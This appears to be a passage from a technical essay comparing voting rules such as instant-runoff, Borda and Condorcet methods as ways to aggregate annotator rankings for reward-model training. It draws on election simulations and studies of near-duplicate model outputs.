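If one answer is at the median, 0.5, and the other four are at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the answer at 0.5 is the first choice of 67.5% of annotators, so plurality, IRV and majority labelling all choose it. Borda instead chooses the answer at 0.15, which has a Borda sum of 3.025, compared with 2.85 for the answer at 0.5. The answer at 0.15 loses to the one at 0.5 by a wide margin, but it beats each of the three answers to its left by more than the answer at 0.5 does. This is because it is so close to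 them that nearly all annotators to their right prefer it.

Under Borda, the second answer outscores the median answer at any position x between 0 and 1/2, provided three answers lie further out on the same side. Its lead is (1/2 − x)/2, which is always positive. Even an answer at 0.01 could win, so no interval around the median is an exclusion zone for Borda unless it covers almost the whole line.

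Probably the best argument for IRV over the usual training method is that an answer with more than half of the first choices always wins. On a lopsided slate, pooled training can give its highest score to an extreme answer even when two thirds of annotators prefer the answer at the median to everything else. IRV would choose the answer at the median in that case.

On a large and evenly spread slate, Borda does very well. The average share of annotators who prefer an answer at y to an opponent placed at random is

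1/4 + (3/2) × y(1 − y)

which is highest at y = 1/2. As evenly spread answers are added, the Borda winner gets closer and closer to the median. The theorem for IRV places its winner only somewhere in the middle two thirds, however many answers there are. So IRV protects better against a badly chosen slate, and pooled training may well be less extreme on a representative one.

### Populations that are not evenly spread

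Real annotators are unlikely to be evenly spread. The same argument works for any symmetric population in which the last moderate answer can be sure of a third of the first choices. Let F(t) be the share of annotators at or below position t. Tomlinson and colleagues consider a possible zone from c to 1 − c and ask what happens when the last answer inside it is at x, with rivals just outside at both edges. The interval is an exclusion zone if

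F((x + 1 − c)/2) − F((x + c)/2) ≥ 1/3 for every x from c to 1/2

The left side is the share of annotators closest to x. Symmetry covers positions above 1/2. If annotators are evenly spread, F(t) = t, so the left side is 1/2 − c for every x, and the condition becomes c ≤ 1/6, as before.

The condition is simpler for what Tomlinson and colleagues call a moderate population, where the density of annotators never falls on the way from either end to the centre. The stretch of line that x attracts moves with x but keeps the same width. It contains the fewest annotators when x is at the edge of the zone, because the stretch is then furthest from the centre. In that position it runs from c to 1/2, so the condition is F(1/2) − F(c) ≥ 1/3. Half the annotators are below 1/2, so the condition simplifies to F(c) ≤ 1/6.

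So in a moderate population the zone can leave out the outermost sixth of annotators at each end, and the guarantee gets stronger as more annotators agree on a central position. For example, if the density rises linearly from zero at each end to a peak in the middle, F(c) is 2c² on the left half and the zone runs from about 0.29 to 0.71. If at least one answer on the slate is in that range, the IRV winner is at most 0.21 from the median, compared with 1/3 for evenly spread annotators.

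The guarantee weakens and eventually fails for populations with more people towards the ends than in the middle. It also depends on symmetry. Tomlinson and colleagues expect IRV to have exclusion zones for asymmetric populations, by the same squeezing argument, but they don't derive these zones, and they warn that the zones may be less tidy.

The shape of the distribution doesn't matter if annotators rank answers by how many other annotators lie between them and each answer, rather than by distance. Every population is evenly spread by this measure, by definition, and Tomlinson and colleagues note that all their results for evenly spread voters then apply. The zone always consists of the middle two thirds of annotators. It is hard to say whether people judge answers this way, since they would need some sense of which views are common as well as which are close to their own.

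### When plurality picks the more moderate answer

An exclusion zone limits the worst case and a lower variance describes the average, but neither implies that IRV is at least as moderate as plurality on every slate. That depends on the number of answers.

Ties aside, with three or four answers, IRV never picks a winner further from the median than plurality does. With three answers, the plurality winner has the most first choices, so it can't be eliminated first. It therefore reaches the last round, where it can lose only to an answer nearer the median.

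With four answers, IRV can remove the plurality winner in the second round only if both other survivors have overtaken it. Both must have gained votes from the first answer removed, so that answer stood between them and the plurality winner is at one end of the line. The survivor next to the plurality winner must be nearer the median, since otherwise the plurality winner would have had an outright majority. The last round picks whichever survivor is nearer the median, so the final winner is also less extreme than the plurality winner.

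In an earlier paper, *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, Grofman and Feld (2004) prove that with four or fewer alternatives, IRV is at least as likely as plurality to choose the Condorcet winner. They assume only single-peaked preferences and honest rankings. Suppose the Condorcet winner also has the most first choices but no majority. With four alternatives, it must then be one of the two inner ones. The end alternative next to it can gain votes only if the Condorcet winner is eliminated, so it always stays behind the Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner is therefore never in last place while three or more alternatives remain, and it wins any contest between two.

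Five answers are enough to break the pattern. If annotators are evenly spread and the answers sit just above 0 and at 1/5, 1/2, 4/5 and 1, the first-choice shares are about 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. Plurality picks the answer at the median, 1/2. IRV first removes the two end answers, whose votes raise 1/5 and 4/5 to 0.35 each. The median answer still has 0.30, so it is eliminated next. The last round is a tie between 1/5 and 4/5, each 0.3 from the median.

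Grofman and Feld had already given a similar example, with candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91 on a scale from 0 to 100. The candidate at 50 narrowly leads on first choices, but once the two outermost candidates are eliminated, those at 29 and 71 each have almost twice as many votes as the one at 50. In both examples the extreme candidates can't win, but their votes go to the candidates next to them, which hurts the one in the middle. Nearly all the slate sizes used for InstructGPT are large enough for this to happen.

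Such cases seem to be the exception. Grofman and Feld cite simulations by Anthony McGann in which IRV generally finds the Condorcet winner more often than plurality does, almost regardless of how voters are distributed on the line. They also cite a recount of five American Psychological Association elections, each under two assumptions about how voters would have completed their rankings. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of the ten results, and plurality failed in five.

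The Coombs rule avoids the problem on a line by eliminating the answer with the most last places instead of the one with the fewest first places. Grofman and Feld prove that it always chooses the Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked and voters rank honestly. Nobody ranks the Condorcet winner last while there are answers on both sides of it, and once it is at one end, a majority ranks the answer at the other end last. Coombs also chose the Condorcet winner in all ten recounts. A developer who has the full rankings that IRV needs could use Coombs instead, and on a line it would always select the most moderate answer.

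### Less idealised voters

All the theorems about IRV above assume complete rankings and voters who place every candidate correctly. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, examine what happens when these assumptions are relaxed. They start from a study by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, who used a large US survey of political attitudes to place each state's voters on a line. Atkinson and colleagues drew four voters at random to be the candidates, had everyone rank all four by distance, and repeated this 100,000 times per state. Condorcet winners were usually much closer to the median voter than IRV winners were.

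McCune and colleagues then built models in which some voters rank only some of the candidates and preferences are only approximately single-peaked. Most of the difference between IRV and Condorcet methods disappeared, but partly because the Condorcet winners became less moderate, which makes the result less encouraging for IRV. In these models, Borda often picked winners closer to the median than either IRV or Condorcet methods did.

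It isn't clear which version of the model describes annotators better. Annotators paid to rank a whole slate will usually complete the ranking, which matches the idealised version and favours Condorcet methods over IRV. But they also make mistakes and disagree about where an answer lies, like the voters in the more realistic models. In that case, the results for Borda, and therefore for pooled training, are more relevant.

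## When instant-runoff voting eliminates the middle answer

On the slate with answers at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, IRV eliminates the answer at the median and picks one 0.3 away. The table adds the information needed to apply the other rules to the same slate, again with annotators spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Distance from median | First choices | Borda sum | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
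| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0 |

The answer at 0.5 beats each of the others by 65% to 35%, so majority labelling ranks it first. It also has the highest Borda sum, so pooled training ranks it first too. On this slate, switching from either of these usual procedures to IRV would make the reward model more extreme.

This kind of elimination is usually called a centre squeeze. All the annotators who favour 0.2 or 0.8 rank 0.5 second, but IRV counts a second choice only after the first choice is eliminated, and 0.5 is eliminated before that happens. The "complicated" answer in the party example lost in the same way.

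Moderate rivals threaten the median answer more than extreme ones do. If annotators are evenly spread and the rivals are at c and 1 − c, the answer at 0.5 gets 1/2 − c of first choices. Rivals at 0.05 and 0.95 leave it 45%, while rivals at 0.3 and 0.7 leave it only 20%. Only rivals less than 1/3 from the median can eliminate the median answer, which limits how extreme the winner can be.

Centre squeezes also happen in real elections. McCune and colleagues describe the 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat, in which the candidates were, from left to right, Mary Peltola, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Begich would have beaten either rival head-to-head, but he had the fewest first-choice votes, so IRV eliminated him. Peltola then beat Palin in the final round.

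### How often it happens with three answers

For three answers placed at random and evenly spread annotators, the frequency of centre squeezes has an exact value. The answers divide the line into four gaps, g₁ to g₄ from left to right. The middle answer has the fewest first choices when

g₃ < 2g₁ and g₂ < 2g₄

Each condition holds with probability 2/3, and they are independent, so both hold on 4/9 of slates. On a quarter of all slates, both conditions hold and an outer answer has an outright majority, so it is the Condorcet winner and IRV correctly picks it. The other slates where both conditions hold, 7/36 or about 19% of the total, are centre squeezes.

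The same method gives the share of slates on which each rule misses the Condorcet winner, which is also the most moderate answer.

| Rule | Training procedure with this order | Misses the most moderate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Favourites only | 38.9% |
| IRV | None of the usual ones | 19.4% |
| Borda | Pooled Bradley-Terry | 16.7% |
| Copeland | Majority labelling | 0% |

IRV misses the most moderate answer half as often as plurality does, and slightly more often than Borda. But IRV and Borda never miss it on the same slate. With three answers, IRV misses the most moderate one only when it is between the other two, and Borda only when it is at one end.

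With three answers and single-peaked preferences, Borda avoids the centre squeeze however polarised the annotators are, although this doesn't extend to larger slates. Call the answers a, b and c from left to right, and suppose b is the Condorcet winner. Everyone who prefers a to c also prefers b to c, because b lies between them, so b does at least as well against c as a does. Since b also beats a head-to-head, its Borda score is higher than that of a, and by the same argument higher than that of c.

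When the most moderate answer is at one end, it has a majority of first choices, so IRV always picks it. Borda may pick the answer next to it, as it did with answers at 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9. These misses are rarer than centre squeezes but tend to be larger, which is why Borda's typical distance from the median was slightly greater than IRV's for three random answers.

The effect of switching from pooled training to IRV therefore depends on the answers the language model produces. The switch is likely to make the reward model more extreme if those answers usually fall on both sides of the median annotator, with a moderate answer in between, and less extreme if they all lean the same way.

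### When the exclusion zone reverses

Polarisation makes centre squeezes more likely because fewer annotators are close enough to the middle answer to rank it first. Tomlinson and colleagues show that IRV still has an exclusion zone around the centre under mild polarisation, but that the zone reverses when polarisation is severe.

Consider a symmetric population whose density never rises on the way from either end to the centre. The last answer inside a possible zone from c to 1 − c is then weakest at 0.5, where annotators are scarcest. With rivals just outside the zone, its share of first choices is 1 − 2F(c/2 + 1/4), where F(t) is again the share of annotators at or below t. For this share to be at least a third, c can be no larger than

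2(F⁻¹(1/3) − 1/4)

where F⁻¹(1/3) is the position with a third of the annotators below it. For example, if the density falls from 1.2 at each end to 0.8 in the middle, the zone runs from about 0.12 to 0.88. It was 1/6 to 5/6 for evenly spread annotators, so mild polarisation weakens the guarantee without removing it.

The formula gives a zone only if less than a third of annotators are below 1/4. To see why, suppose the answers are at 0, 0.5 and 1. The midpoints are at 1/4 and 3/4, so everyone in an outer quarter of the line ranks the answer at that end first. If each outer quarter holds more than a third of the annotators, less than a third remain for the median answer at 0.5, and IRV removes it first even though the other two answers are the most extreme possible.

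Tomlinson and colleagues prove a general version of this for any F with F(1/4) above 1/3 and any c of at least 2F⁻¹(1/3). If the slate has at least one answer between 0 and c and at least one between 1 − c and 1, the IRV winner must come from one of those two regions. When only one answer is left between 0 and c, every annotator between 0 and c/2 ranks it first, and they make up at least a third of all annotators. The same is true at the other end. Once each end is down to one answer, the answers in between share at most a third of first choices, so one of them is eliminated each round until none remain.

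Suppose the density falls in a straight line from a peak at each end to zero in the middle, the reverse of the earlier example of a moderate population. Then each outer quarter contains 37.5% of annotators, and the smallest c is about 0.42. If at least one answer lies on each side of the central strip from 0.42 to 0.58, no answer inside the strip can win.

With answers at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, only 9% of this population ranks the median answer first, while 45.5% ranks each of the other two first. The median answer still beats both of them head-to-head, by 54.5% to 45.5%, and has the highest Borda score. Polarisation reduces the median answer's lead under the usual training procedures, but IRV eliminates it in the first round.

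The Beta(α, α) family of distributions helps show where the threshold is. Annotators are evenly spread when α = 1, with more of them near the centre at larger values and more near the ends at smaller ones. Tomlinson and colleagues find that the threshold is α = 1/2, where exactly a third of annotators are in each outer quarter. About a fifth are in each outer tenth, twice as many as in an even spread.

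At that threshold, IRV already gives a worse result on the slate with answers at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85. It chooses 0.4 when annotators are evenly spread, but with a Beta(1/2, 1/2) population it eliminates 0.3 and then 0.4, and 0.2 narrowly beats 0.85 in the last round. Pooled training and majority labelling both still rank 0.4 first.

More extreme opinions don't always hurt the middle candidate. Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, study a model with one candidate at the median and two partisan candidates, one drawn at random from the voters on each side. If only the voters who were already extreme move further out, the partisan candidates tend to be more extreme too. That leaves more voters closest to the median candidate, whose chances improve. If moderate voters also move outwards, the median candidate loses nearby supporters, and this usually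 outweighs the benefit of facing more extreme opponents.

This offsetting effect may be weaker in reward modelling, because a language model supplies the answers rather than the annotators. If annotators become more polarised while the model's answers stay the same, the median answer can only lose first choices.

### Simulated elections with American voters

The simulations in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) offer some evidence of how polarised a population would have to be in practice for this to matter. They used the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans, and placed voters between −0.5 and 0.5 according to how strongly each identified with the Democratic or Republican party. In most states, this gave a distribution with two peaks, one towards each end.

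Foley reports on the Election Law Blog that Condorcet methods tended to produce more moderate winners than IRV in every state, and that the difference was much larger in states with two-peaked electorates. Reformers often promote IRV as a remedy for polarisation, but Atkinson and colleagues point out that it performs worst relative to other ranked-ballot rules in the places where reformers most want to use it.

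But party loyalty is not the same as ideology. McCune and colleagues note that someone on the far left may not call themselves a strong Democrat, and someone who supports neither party may be a libertarian rather than a centrist. They used a different question from the same survey, which asks people to place themselves on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative.

The answers usually form three peaks, so McCune and colleagues simulated elections with three-peaked electorates. They also built two-peaked versions by moving many of the people in the middle to one side or the other, according to their party preference. Each simulated electorate had 100,001 voters, and they ran 100,000 elections, with three or four candidates, for each combination of state, electorate and voter behaviour.

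### Six models of voter behaviour

The idealised model assumes that everyone votes, ranks every candidate and knows exactly where each candidate stands. McCune and colleagues compared it with five others. For four-candidate elections, these were:

- **Distance-based partial ballots:** voters rank only candidates within 0.26 of their own position.
- **Random partial ballots:** 34% of voters list one candidate and 20% list two, regardless of position.
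- **Abstention:** people vote only if some candidate is within 0.14 of them.
- **Misperception:** each voter misjudges each candidate's position by a random amount of up to 0.14 in either direction.
- **Combined:** distance-based partial ballots, abstention and misperception all apply. McCune and colleagues call this "most realistic" but say they don't know whether it really is.

They chose the settings for partial ballots to match American ranked-ballot elections, in which about a third of voters typically list only one candidate. The amount of misperception has no such empirical basis.

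The table gives the distance between the winner and the median voter in four-candidate elections with two-peaked electorates, averaged over all the states. It includes Bucklin voting, which counts first choices, then adds second choices, and so on until at least one candidate has a majority. The candidate with the highest total then wins.

| Voter behaviour | Plurality | IRV | Condorcet | Borda | Bucklin |
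|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.101 | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| Distance-based partial ballots | 0.197 | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.157 | 0.137 |
| Random partial ballots | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.129 | 0.127 | 0.110 |
| Abstention | 0.203 | 0.182 | 0.140 | 0.158 | 0.155 |
| Misperception | 0.212 | 0.141 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| Combined | 0.203 | 0.183 | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.163 |

In the idealised model, IRV winners are 40.6% further from the median than Condorcet winners. When voters leave distant candidates off their ballots, the difference falls to 2.8%, because Condorcet winners become much more extreme while IRV winners hardly change. The difference is 5.8% in the combined model, where every rule does worse than in the idealised one.

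IRV is better than plurality, which uses only first choices, in every row, so centre squeezes don't cancel its advantage. Borda has a lower average distance than IRV in every row except distance-based partial ballots, but this partly depends on the number of candidates. With three candidates and the idealised model, IRV is slightly better than Borda in two-peaked electorates, with an average distance of 0.144 against 0.149.

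The voting methods differ less when the electorate is less polarised, but their order doesn't change much. With four candidates, three peaks and idealised voters, the averages are 0.156 for plurality, 0.112 for IRV, 0.099 for Borda, 0.094 for Bucklin and 0.086 for Condorcet.

Condorcet methods do less well in the combined model. With two peaks and four candidates, they don't have the lowest average distance in any state. Bucklin does best in 29 states, Borda in 21 and IRV only in Vermont, counting the District of Columbia as a state. McCune and colleagues conclude that Condorcet methods may not be the best choice for someone whose main aim is moderation.

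In Michigan, with a three-peaked electorate and the combined model, IRV and Condorcet winners are about equally far from the median on average, but the two methods choose different winners in about 35% of elections. IRV more often elects somewhat liberal or centrist candidates, and Condorcet more often elects somewhat conservative ones.

McCune and colleagues give conflicting figures for the difference between IRV and Condorcet in Michigan's two-peaked electorate. In the idealised model, the average distances are 0.189 for IRV and 0.134 for Condorcet, a difference of 41%. The researchers later give this difference as 32.2% and say it falls by 75.5% in the combined model. The distances in their appendix support 41%, which makes the fall about 81%. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, since both methods have the same average distance in the appendix, 0.201, when voters leave out distant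 candidates.

### What a partial ballot means among annotators

Whether these results apply to reward modelling depends mainly on why an annotator's ranking is incomplete and how the developer treats the gaps. Election counts usually treat any candidate a voter leaves off as worse than every candidate the voter ranks. This is why partial ballots hurt moderate candidates under Condorcet methods.

In the polarised population with answers at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the median answer's lead over 0.2 depends on annotators who favour 0.8 and rank 0.5 second. Suppose some of the annotators who favour either outer answer name only that favourite. Those who name only 0.8 no longer count for 0.5 against 0.2, but those who name only 0.2 still count against 0.5. Once more than about 20% of the outer annotators do this, 0.5 loses to both 0.2 and 0.8, and majority labelling and pooled training would both rank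 it last.

Candidates might exploit the same effect. McCune and colleagues calculate that in the Alaska election, Peltola would have replaced Begich as the Condorcet winner if about 8,500 more Palin supporters had listed only Palin. Palin encouraged her supporters to do this, but only 36% did.

Instead of following the election convention, a developer can use only the comparisons that annotators made and treat the rest as unknown. In the polarised example, the annotators who name only 0.2 then have no effect on the contest between 0.2 and 0.5, and the median answer wins however many annotators leave it out. IRV would still eliminate the median answer, because it has only 9% of first choices under either convention.

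Treating gaps as unknown makes most sense when the developer caused them by showing each annotator only some of the responses to a prompt. If the developer chooses those responses at random, a gap is unrelated to the annotator's opinion, and the recorded comparisons still give a fair estimate of what the whole pool prefers. So the results for random partial ballots don't directly apply here, even though the rankings may look similar.

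Distance-based partial ballots are a closer match when annotators may stop ranking once the remaining answers all seem unacceptable. Omitting an answer is then evidence that the annotator finds it unacceptable, and ignoring that evidence could make the median answer look more popular than it is. The developer could avoid the problem by requiring a complete ranking, which is easier to demand of paid annotators than of voters.

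Annotators also misread answers, as voters misjudge candidates, but this barely narrows the gap between IRV and Condorcet methods. In the misperception model, errors changed about 55% of ballots in four-candidate elections, but on average they barely moved the IRV or Condorcet winners, and they brought Borda winners closer to the median. If annotators rank the whole slate and their main failing is random error, these simulations favour both of the usual training procedures over IRV.

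## Near-duplicate answers and the choice of candidates

Atkinson and colleagues drew their simulated candidates at random from the voters, so the candidates were about as varied as the electorate. By contrast, a developer usually builds a slate of model responses by sampling one language model several times, independently, on the same prompt. If the model produces a few answers most of the time, the slate can contain the same answer several times in different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions then reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference.

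Similar candidates can split the vote in elections too. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1934 race for governor of Oregon, which a Democrat won although two Republicans together had far more votes. Political parties can prevent this by nominating one candidate each, but nothing similar limits the number of paraphrases on a slate. A developer can merge exact copies, but it is harder to decide what to do with two answers that differ slightly in tone or detail.

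### How varied sampled answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the similarity between responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. A similarity of 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, so sampling from several models may not add much variety.

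However, two responses to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, which makes them look similar even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas also had similarity scores above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but less than the raw scores suggest.

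Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label the images in 750 responses from 15 models that were asked for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and many other images appeared in small numbers. Of the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. If four of these were drawn at random, all four would be about rivers roughly half the time. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so this is close to a worst case.

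Training on human preferences may add to the repetition. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that this training reduces variety and that annotators tend to prefer responses the original model was already likely to produce. But it also finds that some models' answers vary more than they should, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Copies that pull pooled training off centre

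Suppose annotators are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a slate has three copies of an answer at 0.20, one answer at 0.21 and one at 0.50. Annotators split evenly among the identical copies.

| Answer | Copies | First choices, all copies together | Borda sum, each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.205 | 1.555 |
| 0.21 | 1 | 0.150 | 2.740 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.645 | 2.595 |

Pooled training, which follows the Borda order, ranks 0.21 first, although 64.5% of annotators like 0.50 best. IRV, plurality and majority labelling all choose 0.50. The copies help 0.21 because each one adds a comparison that 0.21 wins with 79.5% and 0.50 wins with 65%. With two copies the scores would be tied, and the third puts 0.21 ahead.

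The example assumes that annotators can reliably tell 0.20 from 0.21. If they were indifferent between the two, the Borda sum of 0.21 would fall to 1.855 and 0.50 would win easily. But the problem also arises when the difference is easier to notice. If the answer at 0.21 moves to 0.30, it still beats 0.50, by 2.65 to 2.55. With only one copy of 0.20 on the slate, 0.50 would win.

Paraphrases can also differ in quality. A slate might contain answers at 0.50 and 0.20, plus a clumsier version of the second that everyone ranks just below the original. The original at 0.20 has a Borda sum of 1.35, with 1 against its clumsy copy and 0.35 against the answer at 0.50. The answer at 0.50 has 0.65 against each of the other two, or 1.30. Adding the clumsy copy therefore puts the original at 0.20 first, even though 65% prefer the answer at 0.50.

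*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that enough inferior copies can overturn any Borda victory unless the voters are unanimous. If a share s of annotators prefers the original winner, the number of copies must exceed (2s − 1)/(1 − s). Overturning a 90% majority therefore takes at least nine copies.

### Copies that split a moderate majority

Under plurality, near-duplicates of an answer split its votes and can make it lose. With answers at 0.10 and 0.50, evenly spread annotators prefer 0.50 by 70% to 30%. If three paraphrases of the answer at 0.50 split that 70% into 25%, 23% and 22% of first choices, plurality picks the answer at 0.10, which still has 30%.

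IRV first removes the paraphrase with 22%, and its votes go to the other two paraphrases. If both then have more than 30%, IRV removes 0.10 next, leaving only paraphrases. Otherwise it removes the weaker paraphrase, and the remaining one beats 0.10 by 70% to 30%. Pooled training and majority labelling also choose a paraphrase of the moderate answer here.

A developer who trains on favourites therefore risks penalising whichever answer the language model repeats most. With pooled training, the repetition can instead help one version of that answer, or a neighbouring answer that easily beats the copies. IRV avoids both problems in these examples.

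### Independence of clones

The economist Nicolaus Tideman formally defined this kind of protection in 1987. Candidates in a set are clones if no voter ranks a candidate from outside the set between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a member of the set wins, or whether any particular candidate outside it wins.

IRV has this property because of how it transfers votes. When it eliminates a clone while another remains, every ballot it transfers goes to another clone, so the set keeps all its votes. When it eliminates a candidate outside the set, that candidate has fewer votes than any single clone, and so fewer than the clones combined. That candidate would also have been last if the set had been a single candidate. IRV therefore eliminates the other candidates in the same order however many clones there are. Freedman (2026) chose IRV for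 this property in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*.

The guarantee doesn't cover which clone wins. Berker and colleagues give a 12-voter example in which IRV elects one of two clones even though nine voters prefer the other. The preferred clone has two first choices and the other has three, so IRV eliminates the preferred one first. In reward modelling, IRV could similarly choose the right stance but in a version that most annotators consider badly written.

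When answers lie on a line, majority labelling offers similar protection against clones, because copies of other answers can't change which answer is nearest the median. In that case, protection against clones is a reason to prefer IRV to pooled training or plurality, but not to majority labelling. If majorities form a cycle, however, copies of one answer give extra wins to whichever answer beats it, which can change the Copeland winner.

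### When the copies are not exact

Paraphrases are rarely exact clones in Tideman's sense, because a few annotators will usually rank another answer between them. For example, with paraphrases at 0.50 and 0.52 and a rival at 0.20, annotators between 0.35 and 0.36 rank the rival second. If annotators are evenly spread and two answers are a distance d apart, a rival outside the pair separates them on at most a fraction d/2 of the ballots.

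Delemazure's *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that with four or more candidates, IRV's independence-of-clones guarantee can fail no matter how few voters rank another candidate between the clones. One version of the counterexample has 45 voters.

| Annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 10 | a, b, c, d |
| 10 | b, a, c, d |
| 10 | d, a, b, c |
| 11 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
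| 2 | b, d, a, c |

Only the last four annotators rank anything between a and b. With all four responses on the slate, IRV removes d, then c, then b, and a wins. Without b, IRV removes c first, because c has 11 votes and the next-lowest response has 12, and then d beats a by 23 to 22. Leaving a off the slate instead of b also makes d win. So a or b wins only when both are on the slate.

The example depends on very close counts. In any round, an annotator who separates the near-duplicates can shift at most one vote from one answer to another, which changes the gap between two answers by at most two votes. If a share α of annotators separates the pair, adding the second version can't change the result, apart from which version wins, as long as the last-placed answer trailed by more than 2α in every round of the original count. In the 45-annotator example, four annotators separate the pair,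 so this guarantee would require margins of more than eight votes, but the margins are only one vote.

Delemazure also tested the rules on data from a project that trained an AI system to mediate group discussions. In each of 2,581 cases, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of cases, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. For pairs that only one of the five people separated, IRV passed the independence test 85% of the time, plurality 73% and Borda 71%. Ranked Pairs, a Condorcet rule, did about as well as IRV, with 83%. But these pairs aren't necessarily paraphrases, because people may rank two statements next to each other when they find them about equally good.

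### Reweighting pairwise comparisons

A developer can also handle near-duplicate responses without collecting full rankings. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines how a reward model should behave when a near-duplicate of a response is added to its training data. The two versions should get almost the same score, and the scores of all the existing responses should barely change.

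They prove that standard training fails this test even with an exact copy. In their example, 40% of annotators tend to prefer a to b to c, 30% prefer c to a to b, and 30% prefer b to c to a. Individual choices are noisy, so annotators pick each of two identical responses half the time. The Borda sums, with half a win for each response against itself, are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding a copy of c raises the sums to 2.04 for a and 2.14 for b, because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c only 45% of the time. The highest reward moves from a to b, although the copy adds no information about what people want.

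To fix this, they give each response y a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to y than to any other response on the slate. Paraphrases share a region of the space and so divide its weight between them. Training then minimises

−Σ w(y) w(z) [p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + p(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y))] + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

with one term in the first sum for each pair. The fitted rewards follow a weighted Borda order, in which a win against a crowded part of the slate counts for less. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method passes their test, provided that each annotator's opinion changes gradually as responses get further apart.

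In the five-answer example, the weights are 0.645 for the answer at 0.50, 0.15 for the answer at 0.21 and 0.205 for the three copies combined. The weighted win rates are 0.55 for the answer at 0.50, 0.47 for the answer at 0.21 and 0.36 for each copy, so the answer at the median comes first. Reweighted training also ranks the answer at 0.5 first on the slate with answers at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where IRV eliminates it. In these cases, reweighting handles copies as well as IRV does and avoids the centre squeeze.

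Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated annotators with different interests in food, art and romance. Under standard training, adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, while the rewards hardly changed under the weighted method. The researchers designed the test to show the problem and say it doesn't establish how common near-duplicates are in practice.

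Reweighting's main weakness is that someone must define closeness. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the chosen embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses. The Paris test used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, and that model's similarity scores don't reliably separate different ideas. If two answers differ only by the word "not", an embedding might treat them as near-duplicates even though annotators see them as opposites. IRV needs full rankings but no measure of textual similarity.

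### Answers missing from the slate

A voting rule can choose a moderate answer only if the candidates include one, and Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that sets of candidates can be lopsided. They sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 models and checked which values the responses expressed. On average, only 15% of sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values over secular ones, and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security over self-expression. In their survey of people in five countries, by contrast, preferences on both dimensions centred roughly on the balanced responses.

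Sampling more responses would help only slowly. If four independent draws include a traditional response 15% of the time, and the chance is the same for every prompt, each draw has about a 4% chance of producing one. The developer would need about 17 draws for a 50% chance of getting one. Zhang and colleagues found that making the sampling more random didn't reliably widen the range of values either.

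Asking one model to write four responses together, with an instruction to represent diverse values, raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60% and the share with a security-focused response to 53%. Zhang and colleagues then used an AI judge to choose responses according to a given value and fine-tuned models on those choices. The judge preferred the fine-tuned model to the original about 70% to 90% of the time when the choices came from these deliberately varied sets, but only about half the time when they came from ordinary samples, even from 21 different models.

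IRV has the advantage over pooled training when all the answers in a slate lie on one side of the median annotator. Ordinary sampling seems to produce many such slates, at least in English and on these two value dimensions. Deliberately varied slates should contain fewer near-duplicates and more often have answers on both sides of the median. Having fewer near-duplicates makes IRV's protection against clones less useful, and having answers on both sides makes a centre squeeze more likely, so a developer who varies the slates has less reason to switch from pooled training to IRV.

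## Values with more than one dimension and more than two clusters

Zhang and colleagues described responses on two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. A person can combine any position on one with any position on the other, so annotators' values can be represented as points in a plane. Most of the results so far apply only to values on a line. A population in a plane usually has no median annotator, so "extreme" here means far from a stated central point. In the examples below, that point is the obvious center, such as the middle of a square.

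### Majorities that form a cycle

When annotators' values lie on a line, an answer at the median annotator's position wins every head-to-head vote. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) credits Davis, Hinich and Ordeshook with observing that in two dimensions there may be no position that wins every such vote, even if everyone prefers the nearest candidate.

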